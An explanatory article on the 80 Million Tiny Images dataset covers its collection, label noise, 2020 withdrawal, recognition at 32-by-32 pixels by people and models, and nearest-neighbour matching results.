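# The Tiny Images dataset: object recognition from 32-by-32-pixel pictures, and what its withdrawal shows about dataset quality

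## What was Tiny Images, and why was it built?

Tiny Images, also known as 80 Million Tiny Images, was a collection of 79,302,017 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. The computer scientists Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman gathered them from the web for research on object recognition, the task of getting a computer to name what a picture shows. Torralba and Freeman worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Fergus moved from there to New York University around the time of publication. Each picture came with one English noun, the search term that had found it.

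*Tiny images* (Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, 2007), an MIT technical report dated 23 April, described a collection of some 73 million pictures while its makers were still downloading more. *80 million tiny images* (Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, 2008), a journal article, gave the final figures and a web address from which anyone could download the whole set. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) introduced CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 60,000 pictures each, drawn from the collection and with labels that people had checked. On 29 June 2020 the three makers took Tiny Images offline and asked everyone who held a copy to delete it, because an outside audit had found slurs among its nouns and abusive pictures. By then it had been cited more than 1,700 times, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*.

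In a labelled image dataset, every picture has a label, a word for what the picture shows. Researchers give a recognition system a training set, a batch of labelled pictures, and then score it on a test set, a separate batch whose labels the system never sees. They keep the two sets separate because a system that had merely memorized its training set would score perfectly on it and might still fail on every new picture.

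Label noise is the share of labels that are wrong, together with the pattern of the errors. Enough good examples in the training set may outweigh the wrongly labeled ones, but a wrong label in the test set makes the score inaccurate, however well the system has learned, because a correct answer is counted as a mistake.

### The question behind it

Torralba, Fergus and Freeman wanted to know how big a dataset has to be before the simple nearest-neighbour method recognises objects reliably. This method finds the stored pictures that look most like a new picture and uses their labels to identify it. They took the idea from Google's "Did you mean?" feature, which by their account corrected a mistyped query by finding the closest match among billions of stored queries, without analysing the words. Computer vision had put most of its effort into more sophisticated models, and they proposed to see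 how much they could achieve with data alone.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 positions, three colours each), and each number can take 256 values. That allows about 10<sup>7400</sup> different pictures, whereas a person who watched 30 frames a second for a hundred years would see about 10<sup>11</sup>. Nearly all of the possible pictures look like static, and photographs of the world fill only a small and fairly regular part of the space. If they were spread evenly through it, none of 79 million stored photographs would be anywhere near a new one. The only way to find out how many pictures cover that small part well enough is to collect them.

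The object recognition datasets of the time were too small to test how much more data would help. According to Torralba and colleagues, experiments typically used between 100 and 10,000 images over a few classes, and the largest dataset available had 256 classes. Speech researchers routinely trained on a million examples. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, the audit that led to the withdrawal, list about 9,000 images in Caltech101, 30,000 in PASCAL VOC and 37,000 in LabelMe, some of the standard image collections of that era. Tiny Images was roughly eight thousand times the size of the largest experiments Torralba and colleagues described, and it had almost three hundred times as many labels as the 256-class dataset.

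The small format made a collection of this size possible, because the makers' hardware could not store so many pictures at full size. They had run tests in which people still recognised most scenes in colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and they regarded that resolution as the smallest at which the recognition problem was still worth studying.

### The collection, step by step

The list of nouns came from WordNet, a lexical database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, explains that it groups English words into sets of synonyms and links the sets by meaning. For nouns, the most important link runs from the specific to the general. WordNet places "aardvark" under "placental mammal", and the chain continues up through "mammal", "vertebrate", "chordate", "animal", "organism", "living thing" and "object" to the root, "entity". A more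 specific word under a general one is its hyponym, so "aardvark" is a hyponym of both "mammal" and "animal".

Strictly, this is a web rather than a tree, because a word with several meanings appears in several places. The makers turned it into a tree by keeping only each word's most common meaning. But search engines received only the word, not the intended meaning, so they presumably also returned pictures of its other meanings, which ended up in the wrong branch.

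Torralba, Fergus and Freeman took every non-abstract noun from WordNet, reasoning that such nouns were likely to have some visual consistency. Earlier datasets had a few hand-picked classes, but this one was meant to cover everything, so its list was odd. *80 Million Tiny Images* (Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, 2007), a set of slides from an October 2007 workshop, shows the first twenty entries, which include "a-bomb", "aardvark", the Danish town of Aalborg, the river Aare, "a cappella singing" and Arthur Conan Doyle. The nouns therefore included places and named individuals as well as kinds of thing. The labels in the 2007 report include Noam Chomsky, "arithmetician" and "backslapper".

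A program then sent each noun to seven image search engines: Altavista, Ask, Cydral, Flickr, Google, Picsearch and Webshots. The makers chose these because other engines' results overlapped too much with theirs. The program downloaded everything each engine returned, up to 3,000 images per word, which kept the running time reasonable. At the 4.5 images a second given on the workshop slides, fetching 97,245,098 images took about 250 days, which fits the eight months reported in the journal paper.

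The makers shrank each picture to 32 by 32 pixels as they downloaded it. They also kept a second version with the original proportions and a shorter side of 32 pixels, along with the web addresses of the thumbnail and the full-size original, the name of the search engine and the picture's rank in the results. The whole dataset took up 760 GB. The square pictures need only about 244 GB uncompressed, so the second version and these records probably account for much of the rest.

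One filter then removed repeats of the same picture under the same word, and another removed blank images, in which every pixel is identical. Together they cut the total by 18%, to 79,302,017 images. The makers did not remove repeats under different words, because these were hard to find across the whole collection. The same photograph could therefore appear under several nouns, with nothing to connect the copies.

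The 2007 report and the 2008 paper give two snapshots of this process:

| | April 2007 report | 2008 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns sent to the engines | 75,378 | 75,846 |
| Images downloaded | 95,707,423 | 97,245,098 |
| Images left after filtering | 73,454,453 | 79,302,017 |
| Nouns with at least one image | 70,399 | 75,062 |
| Collection time | 6 months | 8 months |
| Disk space | 600 GB | 760 GB |

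Between the two dates, the number of downloads grew by about 1.5 million, but the number of surviving images grew by about 5.8 million. Extra downloads alone cannot explain that increase, so the makers must have changed the filter or the way they counted.

The published noun counts are also inconsistent. The 2008 paper gives the number of non-abstract nouns in WordNet as 75,062, but a few lines later gives 75,846 as the number sent to the search engines. Probably 75,846 nouns were searched and 75,062 returned images, since the difference of 784 matches the paper's remark that about 1% of keywords returned nothing. Elsewhere the paper puts the share of words with no images at around 10%, which looks like either a leftover from the 2007 report or a loose description of words that returned very few images.

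Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled* (2020) reported a third figure for the dataset, more than 53,000 nouns. That is probably the noun count for a spin-off, an online mosaic in which each tile was the average of about 140 pictures for one word. The MIT Alumni Association gave the mosaic's size as 53,464 nouns and 7,527,697 images.

### How many of the labels were right

In 2007, search engines mostly matched queries to the words near a picture, such as captions and file names, rather than to the picture itself. The dataset's makers knew that many results were unrelated to the query and tried to measure how many. For the 2007 report, they checked 78 animal classes by hand, marking whether each picture belonged to its class. Google and Altavista performed best.

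In a broader test in the 2008 paper, Torralba and colleagues drew pictures at random from the first 250 results that each engine had returned for each word, and labelled 3,526 of them by hand. For each engine, they plotted the percentage of pictures that matched the query against their rank in the results. Accuracy fell after the hundredth result and then settled at around 44%. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 44 million pictures were filed under a noun that did not describe them.

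The sample is small, about one picture in every 22,500, but drawing it from the first 250 results seems reasonable. The average word had 1,056 pictures, or about 150 per search engine, so those results cover most of the pictures for a typical word. They cover a smaller share for words near the limit of 3,000 pictures.

Accuracy also varied widely around the average. The makers worked it out for each branch of the WordNet tree and found that the more specific the noun, the more likely its pictures were to match. Bird words reached 80% and mammal words 78%, while words for people reached 44% and those under "artist" only 26%. The branch under "abstract entity", which should have been empty because the nouns were chosen to be non-abstract, scored 15%. The 3,526 pictures were spread over a tree with more than 40,000 end points, so the figures for the smaller branches must rest on very few examples,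 and the order of these numbers is more trustworthy than their exact values. Still, animals did so much better than the rest (71% for the whole animal branch) that the 2007 check, which looked only at animals, must have overstated the accuracy of the dataset as a whole.

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) estimated in *ImageNet* that only 10 to 25% of the images for each concept in Tiny Images were possibly clean. They gave no count to support this and were introducing a rival dataset built on the same WordNet nouns, so the 44% from hand-checked pictures is the better figure. Krizhevsky, who worked with the data and had no rival collection of that size, called the search-term labels "extremely unreliable". On either estimate, more than half of the labels were wrong.

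Torralba, Fergus and Freeman accepted these labelling errors. Other researchers had published ways of removing pictures that did not match their search word, but the makers judged them impractical at this scale. They expected that a new picture's many neighbours would together outweigh individual errors. The workshop slides describe completely wrong labels as "hopefully uniform background noise". Their approach relies on the errors being scattered, not systematically biased towards particular wrong answers. The sample of 3,526 pictures could not settle whether they were, because it measured how often the labels were wrong but not what the mislabelled pictures showed. The makers did warn that objects in web images tend to be large and centred, which is a bias in the pictures themselves.

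The makers labelled a few thousand pictures for their experiments, but nobody reviewed the rest before release or checked which nouns should be on the list. Words only had to be non-abstract, and pictures only had to be non-blank and not repeated under the same word. In their withdrawal statement, reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic* (2020), the makers attributed the offensive material to automated collection from WordNet nouns.

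Large-scale human checking was possible by then, but it cost money. To build ImageNet, Deng and colleagues paid people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each candidate picture showed what it was supposed to show. For each concept, at least ten people judged every picture in an initial sample, and the results determined how many votes the remaining pictures needed. An independent group later found that, on average, 99.7% of the accepted pictures were correct. When Deng and colleagues published their paper, ImageNet held 3.2 million images, about one twenty-fifth as many as Tiny Images.

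## How much can be recognised in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels?

A photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels. Shrinking it to 32 by 32 leaves 1,024, one sixty-fourth as many, which take 3,072 numbers to store in colour. Even the thumbnails on Google's image search in 2007 were about thirteen times larger. If too little detail remained for recognition, neither more pictures nor cleaner labels could have made Tiny Images useful, so its makers first tested how well people could recognise such small pictures.

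### What people could make out

Torralba and colleagues asked six participants to sort 585 colour photographs into 15 types of scene, including bedroom, kitchen, coast, forest, highway and office. Each photograph appeared at one of five resolutions (8, 16, 32, 64 or 256 pixels a side), enlarged smoothly to avoid distracting blocky edges. Participants could look for as long as they liked. Six other people did the same task with greyscale photographs.

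People categorised more than 80% of colour pictures correctly at 32 by 32 pixels, about 7 points below their score at 256 by 256. The score fell steeply at 16 and 8 pixels. A perfect score was impossible at any size because the categories overlap (a street lined with tall buildings fits at least two of them). In greyscale, people needed about 64 by 64 pixels to do as well. A grey pixel is one number and a colour pixel is three, so the two thresholds are similar in the amount of data, at 4,096 numbers for greyscale and 3,072 for colour. When the makers plotted accuracy against the count of numbers instead of pixels, the colour and greyscale curves coincided.

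Twelve people is a small sample. If the photographs were divided evenly among the five resolutions, each had about 117, or eight per type of scene. The sharp drop in accuracy below 32 pixels is probably too large to be due to chance, but the 7-point loss at 32 by 32 could easily have been 4 or 10. The abstract of the 2007 report also goes further than the experiment. It puts 32 by 32 on a par with "multi-mega pixel images", but the largest pictures in the test were 256 by 256.

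In the second test, four people judged whether photographs from the 2006 PASCAL challenge, a public competition for recognition software, contained a car. Each person saw between 200 and 400 pictures with a shorter side of 32 pixels, and they missed about 10% of the cars. Every competing algorithm did worse at the same rate of false alarms, even though it worked from the full-size photographs. In the scene test, too, the best software of the time scored lower at 256 pixels than people did at 32. These comparisons show that the small pictures held enough information for the task, but much of the gap between people and software came from how weak the software of 2006 was.

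### Why small objects need their surroundings

The makers' third test was harder. Participants outlined and named as many objects as they could in colour pictures of 12 to 32 pixels a side, and a referee who had the original photograph, but did not know which resolution the participant had worked from, marked the answers. At 32 pixels people reported about eight objects per picture and named about 80% of them correctly. (They chose which objects to attempt, so the 80% leaves out whatever they could not make out at all.)

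Some of the correctly named objects covered only a handful of pixels, and nobody could have identified them once they were cropped out of their scenes. A few dark pixels can be recognised as a bedside table when they are next to a bed, but not on their own.

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, measured this effect with many more people, 80 in each of ten experiments. They flashed a photograph for a fifth of a second and asked for one word naming the object inside a marked box. When an object measured 16 to 32 pixels and everything around it was hidden, people named it correctly 14% of the time. When the whole photograph was visible, they named it correctly about 66% of the time, 4.7 times as often. For objects of 224 pixels or more, showing the surroundings raised the success rate by a factor of only 1.1.

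Their photographs were 1,024 by 1,280 pixels, so the surroundings were much sharper than anything in Tiny Images. But in another experiment they blurred only the surroundings. A blur with a standard deviation of up to 8 pixels made no detectable difference, while one of 32 pixels removed the benefit of the surroundings. Shrinking such a photograph to 32 by 32 means averaging over blocks of 32 by 40 pixels, which is roughly equivalent to a blur of 9 to 12 pixels. That would be slightly more than the blur that made no detectable difference, which fits the dataset makers' finding that 32 pixels was about the lowest resolution they could use.

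Recognition also tends to fail abruptly. *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (2017) deals with the smallest image patches that people can reliably name. Almost all of them become unrecognisable when their size or resolution is cut slightly further. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) found that neural networks (programs that learn to classify from examples) also fail suddenly, and more severely. Moving the visible region by one row or column of pixels could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

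### Networks trained on shrunken pictures

A network trained on small pictures from the start need not depend on details that only large ones have. *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) tested this on the standard competition version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and roughly 700 to 1,300 training pictures in each. The experiment kept every picture and class and only reduced the size, to 64, 32 and 16 pixels a side. Because people had checked ImageNet's labels, it separates the effect of low resolution from the effect of label noise, which Tiny Images combined.

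Their best network named the right class, out of 1,000, for 59% of new pictures at 32 by 32, and for 81% when allowed five guesses. That roughly equalled AlexNet, the 2012 network that had made the field take neural networks seriously, although AlexNet used pictures with about 50 times as many pixels. Five years of better network design had made up for the lost detail.

The score depended heavily on the network as well as the pictures. At 32 pixels, a network with 130,000 adjustable parameters got 20% right and one with 37 million got 59%. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports 55% at this size for an ordinary network called ResNet-18, and 59% for the averaged predictions of several of them. Both papers used small pictures to make experiments cheap and neither was chasing a record, so 59% is better read as a floor for what 32 pixels allow than as a ceiling. (With ten classes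 in place of a thousand, as in CIFAR-10, networks were already down to about 3% errors in 2017.)

Accuracy also varies widely between classes. Given five guesses per picture, a mid-sized network from the 2017 experiments found the right class for every trolleybus, 80% of bulbuls (a kind of songbird) and only 26% of plastic bags. A trolleybus is big and has a fixed shape, while plastic bags vary so much in appearance that they are presumably hard to recognise at any resolution, and harder at 32 by 32 pixels.

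### Current models on tiny pictures

Many vision models now learn from full-size web pictures with captions and can then classify pictures from datasets they never trained on. The model compares a picture with a short text for each possible class, such as "a photo of a trolleybus", and picks the closest match. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested 66 versions of ten such model families on 15 datasets covering everyday objects, scenes, textures, satellite images, pets, cars and aircraft. They shrank each test picture, enlarged it again to the size the model expected, and counted correct answers.

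The table shows results for EVA-CLIP, one of the stronger model families, next to those for the networks trained on small pictures. The two columns come from different tests, so only the shape of the decline can be compared.

| Side of picture, in pixels | Best network trained at that size, on ImageNet (Chrabaszcz and colleagues) | EVA-CLIP (B/16 version), average over 15 datasets (Pathak and colleagues) |
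|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40% | 28.1% |
| 32 | 59% | 53.5% |
| 64 | 68% | 65.2% |
| 128 | not tested | 68.8% |
| 224 | not tested | 69.6% |

EVA-CLIP's accuracy fell by less than 5 points between 224 and 64 pixels, by 12 more between 64 and 32, and by another 25 between 32 and 16. The curve for people sorting scenes is similar and also steepens around 32 pixels. Many of the model's wrong answers were near misses, such as a vulture taken for a bald eagle or a bubble for a balloon.

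Across the 66 versions, bigger models held up better, and models built for larger input pictures held up worse. The quality of the training data mattered more than the quantity. Models trained on DataComp-1B generally held up better than those trained on LAION-2B, even though LAION-2B has over 500 million more captioned pictures. This result is awkward for Tiny Images, which relied on quantity, although the researchers did not analyse the two collections closely enough to identify which difference between them was responsible.

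Pathak and colleagues also tried to repair the small pictures. At 16 pixels, five programs that sharpen and enlarge photographs lowered accuracy from 25.0%, under the preparation used for this comparison, to between 8.8% and 20.9%. Presumably the programs filled in plausible detail that belonged to some other object. A small trained add-on, which taught the model to treat a blurred picture like its sharp original, raised accuracy slightly, from 28.1% to 31.3% at 16 pixels and from 53.5% to 54.1% at 32.

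Those model families date from 2021 to 2024. *PixelBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the models of 2026 in a more unusual way. It reduced 100 ImageNet photographs to grids of 16, 32 or 64 pixels a side with at most eight colours, and gave the models each grid as text, with a list of colours followed by rows of numbers. The models then chose what the grid depicted from ten options, so guessing would score 10%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48%, 57% and 67% at the three sizes. GPT-5.6 Sol, second overall, scored 29% at 32 pixels, and the weakest of the seven models scored at chance level.

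The 57% score surely understates what a current model could do with a real picture of that size, because eight colours need only 3 bits per pixel, against 24 in Tiny Images, and reading rows of digits is a clumsy way to look at a picture. Astra's score at 32 pixels rose to 76% when Astra itself, rather than a standard shrinking algorithm, had redrawn the photographs as grids, and every other model's average rose too. So recognition depends partly on how the 1,024 pixels are used, and ordinary shrinking, which Tiny Images used, is not the best way to use them.

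### Where 32 pixels are too few

*Native Visual Understanding* (2025) divides the usual tests of vision models into those that are sensitive to resolution (reading text, documents and charts, and picking out fine detail) and those that are relatively robust to it (understanding scenes and classifying objects). Measurements mostly support this grouping, which is not itself a measurement.

Some similar classes are easier to tell apart in small pictures than others. Breeds of cat and dog remain surprisingly recognisable. The EVA-CLIP model above, choosing among 37 breeds, was right 82.5% of the time at 32 pixels and 51.8% at 16. Bird species are harder to recognise. Nishikawa (2026), in *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification*, trained 2,520 networks to find out from how far away a camera at a wind farm could identify six species of eagle, hawk and harrier. Among networks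 trained at 224 pixels, two large ones that had first learned from unlabelled pictures stayed within 5 points of their full accuracy down to 48 or 64 pixels. Three smaller ones of an older, convolutional design needed 112 to 128 pixels to do so.

Retraining on small pictures greatly improved the convolutional networks' scores. One of them, ResNet50, scored 24% at 16 pixels when trained only on large pictures, compared with 17% for guessing, and 72% after retraining at that size. For the two large networks, retraining at 32 pixels lowered scores by 4 and 11 points. A poor score on tiny pictures can therefore come from the training rather than the pictures. This is also a reason for caution about the LR0.FM figures, since none of those models were retrained.

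*When Does Looking Closer Pay Off?* (2026) found that accuracy on a broader range of birds, and on aircraft types, kept rising beyond 224 pixels a side, up to 448. In Tiny Images, the most specific nouns, including bird names, had the most reliable labels. The pictures with the most reliable labels were therefore often those that had lost the details that distinguish one species from another when they were shrunk.

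Small objects are even harder to recognise. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested seven current models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the open Qwen family, on 601 questions about small details in large photographs. The companies' services often shrink a large photograph before the model receives it. The Claude and Gemini models gained 11 to 15 points when the researchers cut each photograph into as many as nine tiles and sent these with an overview, so that the details stayed larger. One example is a car 20 pixels wide in a photograph of 8,000 by 6,000. At 32 by 32, that car would be less than a tenth of a pixel wide. The Tiny Images format was workable partly because objects in web pictures tend to be large and centred.

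Vohra and Xu also tested how well the models could read random five-character codes. On the smallest image, which most of the services did not shrink, the models needed capital letters between 4 and 6 pixels tall to read the code half the time. No model read any code correctly when the letters reached it at less than half its readable size. In a picture 32 pixels high, a 4-pixel letter takes up an eighth of the height, so a shop sign is legible only if it is the main subject of the picture.

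## Did matching against 79 million pictures recognise objects?

Matching did recognise objects, though only coarsely, and it worked best on people. Given a new picture, a program found the 80 most similar pictures in the collection and used their nouns to choose a label, without any model of what a car or a fish looks like. The makers' earlier tests with volunteers had shown that people can recognise objects in pictures this small.

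### Finding the most similar pictures

The same street looks different at noon and at dusk, so the program first adjusted each picture for lighting. It wrote the picture as a list of 3,072 numbers, subtracted their average from each, and rescaled them so that their squares added up to 1. This removes differences in overall brightness and contrast but not in colour.

To compare two pictures, the program subtracted one list from the other, squared each difference and added up the squares to get D². Since the squares in each list sum to 1, D² = 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two pictures. Identical pictures have ρ = 1 and D² = 0, unrelated pictures have ρ near 0 and D² near 2, and a picture and its photographic negative have ρ = −1 and D² = 4.

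Comparing a new picture with the whole collection this way means reading about 244 GB of numbers, so the program compared rough summaries first. It made them with principal component analysis, which finds a small set of patterns that, mixed in the right proportions, reproduce the pictures in a collection as closely as possible. For photographs the most useful patterns are broad and smooth, such as a light top over a dark bottom, because photographs vary more in large patches than in fine detail. The program summarised each picture with 19 proportions in place of its 3,072 numbers, because no more than 19 per picture would fit in the computer's memory.

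The program then shortlisted the 16,000 pictures with the closest summaries, about one in 5,000, and computed exact distances only for those. To measure what this missed, Torralba and colleagues computed the exact distance from 200 random pictures to every picture in the collection. The shortlist contained more than 80% of the 50 closest pictures by exact distance. A search took 30 seconds, or 0.3 seconds with a faster index that had room for only 17 patterns.

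### Allowing for small movements

If a car sits three pixels further left in one picture than in another, the plain distance between the pictures is large. The makers therefore tried two more forgiving measures on the shortlisted pictures. The warping measure tries mirroring the stored picture, shifting it by up to 10 pixels and resizing it, and keeps the version closest to the new picture. The pixel-shifting measure starts from that version and lets each pixel move separately to the best-fitting position in a 5 by 5 window. Trying every shift would be very slow on large photographs but is feasible at 32 by 32.

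In the 2007 report by Torralba and colleagues, warping reduced the distance D² between one pair of pictures from 1.04 to 0.54, and pixel shifting reduced it to 0.32. The corresponding correlations are 0.48, 0.73 and 0.84.

A measure this flexible might match any picture to any other. The makers checked this by comparing a picture of a car with another car and a pair of sunglasses. The other car took on roughly the right pose, but the sunglasses remained a poor match however much the program distorted them. In the recognition tests, pixel shifting beat the plain distance, even though the plain distance had picked the shortlist and must have left out some pictures that would have matched only after shifting.

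### Turning neighbours into a label

A picture's nearest neighbours rarely share a noun. In one example from the workshop slides by Torralba and colleagues, the closest matches to a single picture were labelled "Grover Cleveland", "linnet", "birdcage", "chiefs" and "casing". Counting nouns would therefore not identify the object, so the researchers used the WordNet tree, giving each neighbour one vote for its own noun and one for every more general word above it.

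Suppose the new picture shows a dachshund, and its five closest matches carry the nouns "dachshund", "poodle", "aardvark", "vise" and "chemist". The first three labels are right. The last two are wrong, because both pictures show dogs: one came from a page about workbenches and the other is a chemist's pet. The votes fall like this:

| Choice | Votes |
|---|---|
| Living thing or artifact | 4 to 1 |
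| Animal or person | 3 to 1 |
| Dog or aardvark | 2 to 1 |
| Dachshund or poodle | 1 to 1 |

The wrong labels do little harm here because they fall in different categories, and "chemist" even helps at the top level, since a chemist is a living thing. If both wrong labels had been words for people, "animal" would have won by only 3 to 2, and one more such error would have reversed the result. The method therefore depends on errors being scattered. It also pools pictures from related nouns. To recognise a person, the program could use pictures filed under hundreds of nouns, from "politician" to "taxi driver", as well as those filed under "person".

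Torralba and colleagues printed the vote counts for two pictures, each with 80 neighbours. For a picture of a vise, 36 neighbours voted for "artifact" and 19 for "living thing", while 25 voted for "instrumentality", 14 for "device" and fewer than three for "vise". For a picture of a chemist, 44 voted for "living thing", 33 for "person", 6 for "animal" and fewer than three for "scientist". The researchers presented these as examples of precise classification despite the noise, which is generous because the program had identified the vise only as a device and the chemist only as a person.

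The scheme also assumes that things with similar meanings look alike. Poodles and dachshunds do, but the makers wrote that it was unclear how far this holds in general. Near the top of the tree, a word such as "object" covers things with nothing visible in common, and extra pictures there are of little use.

### How often a close match existed

The method can only work if the collection contains a picture similar to the new one. Three people judged whether pairs of pictures showed the same kind of thing, and they became much more likely to say yes once the correlation between the two pictures passed 0.8. The makers then removed exact repeats by hand and measured how often a picture had a neighbour that close, in samples ranging from about a thousand pictures to the whole collection.

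With all 79 million pictures in the collection, about a third of test pictures had such a neighbour. The 2007 report had put the share at a quarter. The collection had grown by only 8% since then, so most of the difference probably came from a change in the search or from chance (with 200 test pictures, the true share could easily be 27% or 40%). By either figure, most test pictures had no close match.

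The share rose slowly as the sample grew, and the makers noted that they had to multiply the dataset to see an effect. Going from 8 million pictures to 80 million helped roughly as much as going from 800,000 to 8 million, and another similar gain would have needed about 720 million more.

Another experiment tested the matching without using any labels. In a preprint of the 2008 paper by Torralba and colleagues, the program turned each of 1,125 random pictures to four orientations and chose the one whose 50 nearest neighbours matched best, on the theory that few photographs resemble an upside-down one. It chose correctly 52% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and 82% of the time on the quarter of pictures where it was most confident. The collection therefore captured a good deal of what ordinary photographs look like, regardless of how they were labelled.

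### How well it recognised each class

For the main test, people outlined and named the objects in 1,125 pictures drawn at random from the dataset (some of the paper's captions give 1,148). For each class, the program ranked the test pictures by their votes. To keep the test clear-cut, the researchers counted only pictures in which the object was absent or filled at least a fifth of the frame.

"80 Million Tiny Images" scores each ranking by the area under its ROC curve. The program calls a picture a fish if its votes exceed a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more fish. The ROC curve plots the share of fish caught against the share of other pictures wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random picture of a fish gets more votes for "fish" than a random picture without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect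 ranking gives 1.

| Level | Area under the ROC curve, full dataset | Average |
|---|---|---|
| General | geological formation 0.88, location 0.81, body of water 0.77, organism 0.75, drug 0.75, food 0.73, artifact 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Middle | person 0.87, mountain 0.86, river 0.86, vehicle 0.80, plant life 0.79, animal 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Specific | fish 0.86, car 0.85, insect 0.82, bird 0.70, flower 0.70 | 0.79 |

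Results for every class are well above chance, which is a good result for a method that compares raw pixels and uses labels that are wrong more often than right. The average area grew as the makers enlarged the collection from 7,900 pictures to 790,000 and then to 79 million. They extrapolated the trend to the roughly 2 billion pictures in Google's image search and expected further gains.

Torralba and colleagues wrote that performance drops as classes become more specific, but the average areas they printed rise and then fall part of the way back. The 2007 report made the same remark about a different list of classes and a different test set, so the remark may have been carried over from there.

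Some of the areas were calculated from very few pictures. The test set contained 7 insects, 14 drugs, 20 vehicles and 29 fish, compared with 658 organisms. With 7 examples, the insect area could easily be off by 0.1.

When a class is rare, a classifier can also perform poorly in practice despite a high area under the ROC curve. On a typical curve with an area of 0.86, a threshold that catches about 78% of the fish also flags about 22% of everything else. In this test set, about 23 of the roughly 270 flagged pictures would be fish.

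Accurate labels did not guarantee good recognition. Bird words had some of the most accurate labels in the dataset, at 80%, but birds tied for the lowest score. People scored 0.87, while only 44% of the pictures under words for people matched their noun. Frequency and visual layout probably explain these scores better than label noise does. Pictures of people are very common in the collection, and mountains and rivers put large areas of colour in predictable places, which a pixel comparison picks up. A bird is often small, comes in many poses and can appear against almost any background.

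The random test pictures also came from the collection, so they shared its typical features, such as large, centred objects, and some probably had copies filed under other nouns. The makers removed copies by hand when they measured how often close matches existed, but they don't mention doing so for the recognition scores. A few copies among 80 neighbours would not shift a vote much, so I expect the scores to be inflated slightly at the general levels and more for specific classes, where a handful of votes decides the result. Still, random pictures were an improvement on the 2007 test, which used 323 pictures hand-picked because they matched their labels. Even on the hand-picked pictures, some classes reached only 0.65 to 0.70.

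### People in search results

The makers' strongest result came from pictures outside the collection. They searched Altavista for "person" and marked the people in the 1,018 results by hand. Only 544 pictures contained anyone. Past the first 5% of the pictures with people, Altavista's order was no better than random. Sorting the results by their votes for "person" put many more pictures of people near the top.

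The makers compared the neighbour method with a standard face detector of the Viola–Jones type, a program trained specially to find faces. The neighbour method, working from 32-by-32-pixel pictures, performed about as well as the detector did on the full-size photographs. When the makers shrank the photographs to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the detector did far worse.

This is impressive for a method with no training on people, but the comparison favoured it. The task was to say whether a picture contained a person, and the detector could find only fairly large faces turned towards the camera, so it missed anyone walking away. The dataset's makers pointed out this limitation and gave it as a reason for trying another approach. The result therefore shows that matching could rival one off-the-shelf face detector on a broader task than the detector was built for. The test pictures could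 have overlapped with Tiny Images, because Altavista was also one of the seven search engines used to build it, but the workshop slides list the two sets as disjoint.

Matching recognised people better when they took up more of the picture. The dataset's makers explained that a large figure leaves less room for the rest of the picture to vary, and that the noun attached to a picture usually refers to its largest object. To locate a person in a photograph, they cut it into about ten regions, joined neighbouring regions into candidate crops, shrank each crop to 32 by 32 pixels and kept the one with the most votes for "person". They published example results but no score.

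### Why most classes stay rare

Matching recognised people well because about 23% of the pictures in the collection contained a person. A new picture of someone standing on a beach would match pictures of other people standing in similar places, often at the same size and in similar clothes. Few other classes had so many examples.

The makers counted the outlines in their hand-marked test pictures. People made up 29% of them, plants 16%, sky 9% and buildings 5%. The counts for other kinds of object fell away in a long tail, much as word frequencies do in text. Under Zipf's law, the usual description of that pattern, the thousandth most common item appears about a thousandth as often as the first. If the law held exactly here, the thousandth most common kind of object would account for about one outline in 3,400.

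A larger collection gives every class more pictures, but it also brings in new rare classes. The makers had set out to see how far data could replace models, but they concluded that even extremely large databases would always leave many categories with very few examples. Nearest-neighbour matching could work for the common classes, they wrote, but the rest would need "sophisticated object models" and ways of transferring what a system has learned about one class to another.

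In a paragraph of the preprint that is absent from the journal version, the makers said that less label noise would undoubtedly have improved all their results much further, and that the internet contains a disproportionate number of pictures of people.

### Cleaner labels, sharper pictures

Deng and colleagues tested how much cleaner labels and full-size pictures would improve recognition by matching when they introduced ImageNet. They took pictures of 16 kinds of mammal from another dataset, removed any that were also in ImageNet, and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each by plain pixel distance at 32 by 32 pixels. To imitate Tiny Images, they matched against the raw search results for the mammal words. Matching against the hand-checked pictures instead gave better recognition.

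The comparison probably exaggerates how much noisy labels hurt Tiny Images. ImageNet gathered more than 10,000 candidate pictures per concept and kept an average of 737 per mammal concept, so most of the candidates were presumably wrong, whereas 78% of the mammal labels in Tiny Images were right.

Resolution made a bigger difference. Deng and colleagues switched to full-size pictures and compared small patches by the directions of the edges in them, which improved recognition substantially. Even with only 100 pictures per class, this method beat pixel matching against all the tiny pictures. They also found that adding pictures helped, as the Tiny Images paper had reported.

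### What became of nearest-neighbour recognition

Later work kept matching pictures against large collections but stopped comparing raw pixels. Two of the dataset's makers began this change within a year. In *Small Codes and Large Image Databases for Recognition*, Torralba, Fergus and Weiss (2008) described each small picture by how strongly edges ran in 8 directions, at 3 scales, in each of 16 regions. They then trained programs to compress those 384 numbers into a code of at most a few hundred bits, so that similar pictures got similar codes. At 256 bits per picture, all of Tiny Images would fit in about 2.5 GB. A search through 12.9 million web pictures took a fraction of a second.

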